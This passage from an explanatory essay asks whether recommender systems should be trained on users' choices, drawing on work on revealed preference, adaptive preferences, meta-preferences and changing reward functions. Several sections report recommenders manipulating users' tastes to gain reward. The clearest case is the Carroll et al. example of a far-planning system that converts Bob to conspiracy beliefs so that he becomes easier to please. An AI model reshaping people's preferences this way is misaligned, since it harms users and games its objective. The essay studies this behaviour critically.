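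People can also all end up worse off when each chooses what they prefer. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) refers to Amartya Sen's work on the prisoner's dilemma for such cases. Suppose two colleagues each decide whether to spend the evening on a feed full of office gossip. Each rates the evening 3 if neither looks, 2 if both look, 4 if only she looks and 1 if only the other looks. Looking gains her a point whatever the other does, so both look and both get 2 instead of 3. The log correctly shows that each prefers to look, given what the other does. But no log of individual choices will show that both prefer an evening when neither looks, because neither can choose that alone.

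Fanciullo thinks the first two premises seem plausible together because "prefer" has two senses. For example, Jill would love wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober. She prefers the wine in the sense that it attracts her, but prefers the water in the sense that she wants to drink it once she has taken her promise into account. Following the philosopher Chris Heathwood, Fanciullo calls these genuine and behavioural preferences.

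If "preference" means behavioural preference, the first premise is almost true by definition, but the second is implausible, because people also have a behavioural preference for going to dentists they dread. If it means genuine preference, the second premise is more plausible, but Jill is a counterexample to the first. The two premises are therefore plausible together only if "preference" means something different in each.

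None of this refutes revealed preference as a way of studying choice. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) defends it against critics who say it can't work without assumptions about what people believe. An economist who only wants to predict purchases doesn't need the second premise, and Samuelson didn't claim it. Edelman quotes Samuelson's warning that nothing in his 1938 paper touched on welfare economics, except by exposing confusion in the older theory.

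The third premise concerns prediction. *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare* (2025) argues that engineers in many fields maximise accuracy by default, without showing why this should improve anyone's well-being. One problem is that a system can correctly predict that someone will accept and enjoy a recommendation even though she would have been better off without it.

Suppose an app recommends a restaurant across town to a user. She gets 10 units of enjoyment from the meal but loses 7 to the trip, so she gains 3. At a café round the corner, she would have got 6 units and lost 1, for a gain of 5. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose two tests that a recommendation might have to pass. The first requires a high enough probability that the user gains anything at all, and the restaurant would probably pass it. The second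 requires her expected regret, the gap between her gain and the gain from a better alternative, to stay within a set limit. The restaurant gives her 2 units less than the café, so it fails if the limit is under 2. If no option passes, the app can withhold a recommendation and let her decide.

This is a better target than predicted acceptance, but it is hard to measure. Uğurel and Yabe describe the alternative as the best activity the user would have found for herself, yet their formula uses the best activity available anywhere, which she might never have found. They tested the idea on simulated travellers because nobody can observe what a real person would have experienced without the recommendation. The app also needs an estimate of her tastes, and if that estimate comes from a log of outings the app suggested, the recommender has helped to shape it.

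### When a system satisfies tastes it helped to create

Khosrowi and Beck discuss self-fulfilling predictions, which come true because someone acted on them. For example, a service predicts that a viewer will love baking shows and fills her page with them, and a year later she does love them. The prediction was accurate, but a prediction that she would love crime dramas might have been just as accurate.

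This makes the usual justification circular. If a system helps to produce a preference and then satisfies it, high satisfaction can't by itself show that the system is good. Imagine a viewer with no strong tastes who could join either of two services. After a year on one, she would value baking shows at 0.9 and crime dramas at 0.2. A year on the other would reverse those values. Each service shows her what it has led her to like, so she reports a satisfaction of 0.9 whichever she joins. But she would have valued the same programmes at 0.2 if she had joined the other service. Her report shows that she and the service suit each other, but not that she chose well or that the service did her any good.

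How much this weakens the evidence depends on how much a system can change people. Suppose half of all services are good for their users, and 90% of the good ones have satisfied users. If only 30% of the bad ones have satisfied users, then learning that a service's users are satisfied raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 75%. If bad services can reshape tastes well enough that 80% of them have satisfied users, the chance rises only to 53%. The experiments described earlier found little sign that days or weeks of recommendations create lasting new tastes, so satisfaction is still some evidence that a service is good. But we can't infer from those experiments which of these cases years of use would resemble.

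### Every taste has causes

The best reply to this criticism is that all preferences are shaped by outside influences, so if only uninfluenced preferences counted, none would. A viewer may love baking shows because her grandmother baked with her on Sundays, because her friends talk about them, or because she saw an advertisement. Nobody would call her love of the shows false because it began in one of these ways.

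The reply is correct, and it defeats any argument that a preference doesn't matter simply because a recommender shaped it. But it doesn't defeat the circularity argument, which is that the viewer's satisfaction can't prove the recommender served her well, even if her taste is genuine. Similarly, a school that taught its pupils to admire it couldn't cite their admiration as proof of good teaching, even if that admiration was sincere and deserved.

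The reply also leaves open whether some influences discredit a preference. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. A preference that shrinks in this way to fit the available options is called an adaptive preference. Someone whose page has never included subtitled films may say she doesn't care for them, and a service that acts on her answer will keep leaving them out.

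A service could test for this by offering her some good ones. If she soon chooses them regularly, her earlier indifference probably reflected what she had been offered. But the test itself consists of recommendations, so it may have given her a new taste. It is also often sensible to fit one's wishes to one's circumstances. A man of fifty who has stopped wanting to be a professional footballer and now enjoys coaching isn't deceiving himself.

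Another proposed test is whether the person could know what was happening. Franklin and colleagues cite Colburn's argument that covert ways of changing preferences are wrong because they prevent people from correctly understanding why they want what they want. Colburn's account permits learning and deliberate efforts to change one's own character, but it seems to rule out a feed that shifts tastes through a ranking formula its users have never seen. However, few people can explain why they like the food they grew up with, so ignorance of the cause can't be enough to discredit a taste.

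Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin, in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe manipulation as an outsider's deliberate change to someone's preferences without her permission, whether or not she notices. "Deliberate" fits recommenders poorly, because an algorithm rewarded for engagement can change users' tastes without anyone planning it.

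A more useful test for a recommender may be whether it would have produced the preference regardless of its effect on the person. A grandmother who saw that baking made the child miserable would probably have stopped, but a system rewarded only for viewing time will continue as long as the person keeps watching. On this test, a taste is suspect because nothing in the recommender's training would have prevented a harmful one, not simply because it came from a recommender.

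### The case for trusting choices

The strongest defence of choice is that people know their own lives far better than a company or a regulator does. If a preference can be suspect, someone has to decide which ones are. A viewer who watches undemanding comedies every night may be caring for a sick parent and need exactly that. Anyone who overrules her because they think documentaries would be better for her is claiming to know something about her that she doesn't.

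Edelman wants to replace revealed preference but credits it with several strengths. Choices carry detailed information about local circumstances. They show what people do when they have to give something up, rather than what they like to say about themselves. A single choice can combine moral, prudent and whimsical considerations. People who aren't introspective or articulate can make choices as well as anyone else, and those choices leave a record that others can check.

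The alternatives also have theoretical problems. Some behavioural economists propose satisfying a person's "latent" preferences, the ones she would act on if she were perfectly rational. Fanciullo objects that nobody knows how to identify these preferences, and that satisfying them might leave the actual person indifferent or even upset, since her perfectly rational self could have quite different interests. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises the same approach for assuming that each of us has a rational agent inside, whose preferences an economist can recover by correcting our errors.

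Behaviour alone can't show which choices are mistakes. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't learn both what someone prefers and how rational she is without making assumptions about values. Suppose a viewer watches crime dramas until two every morning. The log is the same whether she prefers watching to sleeping or prefers sleep but lacks the willpower to stop. An operator who decides that she has made a mistake is relying on a judgement that doesn't come from the data.

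Even well-meant intervention can backfire. The Chinese video platform that promoted bedtime reminders decided its users should watch less at night, but they watched more. A company with the power to overrule users' choices might also judge what is good for them in ways that favor its revenue.

These are good reasons not to stop people watching what they want, but they don't establish that choices are the right thing to train a system on. A host can respect a guest's decision to have a fourth drink without treating it as an instruction to keep refilling the glass. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also counts against operators who take choices at face value, because they assume the viewer is rational.

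The defence is weakest when it assumes that a recommender is neutral. Somebody has to decide which 25 titles fill the page, so respecting what a viewer picks from it means partly deferring to whoever filled it. Anti-paternalists object to outsiders steering people's lives, so they have as much reason to worry about that as about a regulator. Most proposals for a better standard try to address this concern by using the user's own judgement in some other form.

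### Choices that survive a change of presentation

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed to keep choice as the standard but to use only the choices that don't depend on how the options are presented. Roughly, x counts as better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, regardless of which is listed first or how else the presentation varies. If she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, the rule doesn't rank them.

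In the earlier example of a moderately popular title M and a hit S, the viewer would watch whichever one the service promoted, so the rule wouldn't rank them. The rule therefore removes the false rankings that the recommendation bonus creates, but it also leaves two titles unranked whenever the true gap between them is smaller than the bonus. In practice it would leave even more pairs unranked, because people's moods vary and a single contrary choice is enough to remove a ranking.

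To apply the rule, a service needs to see the same person choose between the same titles under several presentations. Because the service controls those presentations, it would have to vary them at random. The rule also does not protect against a preference shift. If a year of recommendations has led a viewer to love baking shows, she will choose them at the top of the page, at the bottom, and through search, so her taste will count as robust under the rule.

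Someone also has to decide which differences between situations are merely presentation. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that this judgement has to come from outside the theory of preference. Economists may want to exclude choices made under addiction, for example, but a ranking of options contains no definition of addiction and no reason why it disqualifies a choice. Time of day raises the same difficulty. If a viewer picks a thriller at midnight and regrets it at breakfast, her choices don't settle whether the rule should drop the midnight choice as a product of tiredness or keep it because midnight is when she wants a thriller.

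### Preferences about preferences

A person can also have views about her own tastes. Ashton and Franklin call these views meta-preferences and argue that a recommender can't avoid manipulating people unless it takes their meta-preferences into account. They call enjoying a show a righteous pleasure if the viewer is glad she enjoys it, and a guilty pleasure if she wishes she didn't. Dislikes divide in the same way. For example, someone may hate exercise and wish she didn't. A log of plays doesn't distinguish guilty pleasures from righteous ones.

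Meta-preferences can also concern the future. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. Ashton and Franklin say it is wrong for a recommender to change someone's tastes in a direction she doesn't want, or to prevent a change she does want. Under this standard, a viewer who wants to develop a taste for Korean films could say so, and the service could help her. The penalty on preference shifts would wrongly treat that change as damage.

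People also have preferences about how their tastes change. Someone might be glad to acquire a taste for Korean films by reading about them and watching a few, but not by having a service hide everything else. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could describe the likely effect of a recommendation and ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn people about what they will see. It could also show a user its inference that she likes 1970s musicals and let her correct it.

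The method collects its data by asking people, so it has the same practical problems as any survey. It also needs a forecast of how a recommendation will change people, because they can't consent to a change that nobody has predicted. A statement such as "we think you like musicals" might also shift their answers towards it, just as seeing a predicted rating shifts the ratings people give.

A recommender may also be able to shape meta-preferences, which are what a user wants to want. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could change these first, and then change her tastes with her full approval. They say meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, comparing them to a wish to be healthy that survives the smell of a fast-food restaurant. That stability makes them harder to manipulate, but they don't say how much harder.

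It isn't clear that the higher-order wish should win, either. Someone may wish she preferred opera to game shows only because her friends are snobs. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. The usual method for finding what a person truly wants is to imagine her calm, fully informed and with plenty of time. They point out that this method isn't neutral. Some people feel most themselves when emotional and under pressure, so even the choice of method depends on meta-preferences.

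### Asking about values

CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022) summarises an article by Jonathan Stray, Luke Thorburn and Pri Bengani, who conclude that watching people's choices can't tell us what they want or what is best for them. Edelman tries to say what a designer should ask instead. Before a person chooses anything, she has decided what to look for. Someone who makes a witty remark at work chose it over other remarks, but the larger choice was to spend the day looking for witty things to say. Edelman calls such a decision an attentional policy and thinks it reveals more about a person than her final choice does.

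Edelman counts only some of these policies as values, and an interviewer identifies them by asking why the person follows each policy. Suppose a mother looks for films that she and her teenage son can argue about afterwards. If she does it only to keep him off his phone, she would be happy to get the same result another way, or to have a clone sit through the films for her. If she thinks such arguments are part of being close to him, she won't want to hand them over to a clone. Edelman counts the policy as a value only in the second case. He calls a choice meaningful if a value guided the search that led to it.

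Choices that aren't meaningful would count for less. Edelman describes Janet, who takes a miserable job because her children would otherwise go hungry. If she was desperate for any job at all, her decision shows a preference for a better situation more than for that employer. Counting only meaningful choices would stop companies from earning credit by leaving people with no good alternative.

The evidence for the method is slight. Edelman reports that the signs of a value almost always appear together, but gives no data, and the interview transcript promised in the appendix of the 2021 draft is still to be done. Edelman also doesn't claim that such interviews could supply enough data for a recommender, and admits that they require more introspection and eloquence than a click and are harder to verify.

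*Full-Stack Alignment*, of which Edelman is the lead author, presents interviews like these as part of a larger programme to record the reasons behind people's preferences. The paper describes the programme as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It also gives a strong reason to doubt that ordinary preference surveys are more neutral. The number of possible comparisons is infinite, so whoever writes a survey has to pick a few, and can't do so without some idea of what people might value.

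A recommender interferes with Edelman's method because it does the searching. The mother who would have searched for films to argue about now looks at 25 titles that a model found for her. The log then lacks the search that was supposed to reveal her values, and an interviewer has to rely on what she remembers looking for elsewhere. After years of use, she may also have learned to look for whatever the service supplies. The draft does not test whether people would describe the same values after using different recommenders.

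### Which self should judge

Some of the researchers who proposed the penalty on preference shifts have since asked whether any standard could work if a system can change the person who applies it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give each state of a person's mind its own rule for scoring what the system does. The system's actions can move her from one state to another, so a single action may get several scores, and the designer has to decide which score counts.

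In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently scores the conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who scores them at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0. If each step is scored by Bob's opinion at the time, showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Any system that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him, and he will then be satisfied.

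Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time use this standard without stating it, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. They also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible selves and can't change back. If the changed self is even slightly easier to please on average, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change. As with the talent contests described earlier, the extra satisfaction eventually outweighs whatever is lost in changing the person.

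Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces the reader's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will keep showing such headlines, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid them. Carroll and colleagues say this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

They compare eight standards, all of which fail in at least one example.

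| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Locks in her first preferences |
| The person she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her improve beyond that |
| The person at each moment, if her preferences develop as they would have without the system | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
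| The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | Still rewards misleading headlines, and limits what the system can do |
| One version of her that the designer considers the right one | The designer has to pick it |
| Every version of her that could come about | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

Following the preferences a person had at the start can harm him, even though it sounds like the safest way to prevent manipulation. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system arrives, it will work to keep him believing them. It can even push someone into a life he will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike being one. A system that follows his original ambition will turn him into a poet and encourage him to remain one for as long as he lives, even though he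 rates every day of it −10.

The last standard in the table comes closest to satisfying everyone. The system may act only if every possible version of the person would consider the result at least as good as not having the system. Suppose that, without a recommender, a viewer would find police dramas she values at 0.6. A recommender passes if it finds her a police drama that her present self and any future self would value at 0.8. It fails if it introduces her to Korean films that she values at 0.1 now but would value at 0.9 later, because her present self prefers the dramas she would have found without it. The standard blocks the conversion of Bob for the same reason.

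Suppose the scores in Bob's example stay the same, but the system is teaching him to enjoy something worthwhile that he finds tedious at first. Its influence can then seem desirable. Most people would treat the two cases differently, but Carroll and colleagues show why the mathematics can't distinguish them: the scores of Bob's two selves don't establish which self is right. The researchers assumed complete knowledge of what every self would prefer and of how each action would change the person, so more data wouldn't resolve the difficulty.

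A real service would have much less information. Several of the standards depend on what would happen if the system did nothing, and a streaming service with an empty home page isn't a realistic comparison. They may also depend on what a viewer would have thought after a year of another system's recommendations, but the service can only survey her after a year of its own.

Carroll and colleagues don't consider the problem hopeless. People help friends and children whose wishes change, usually in ways that everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of whether earlier or later wishes should take priority. A teacher who persuades a reluctant pupil to finish a difficult book overrides what the pupil wants today, and few would call it manipulation. But the teacher relies on a judgement about the book's worth as well as a prediction that the pupil will eventually be pleased.
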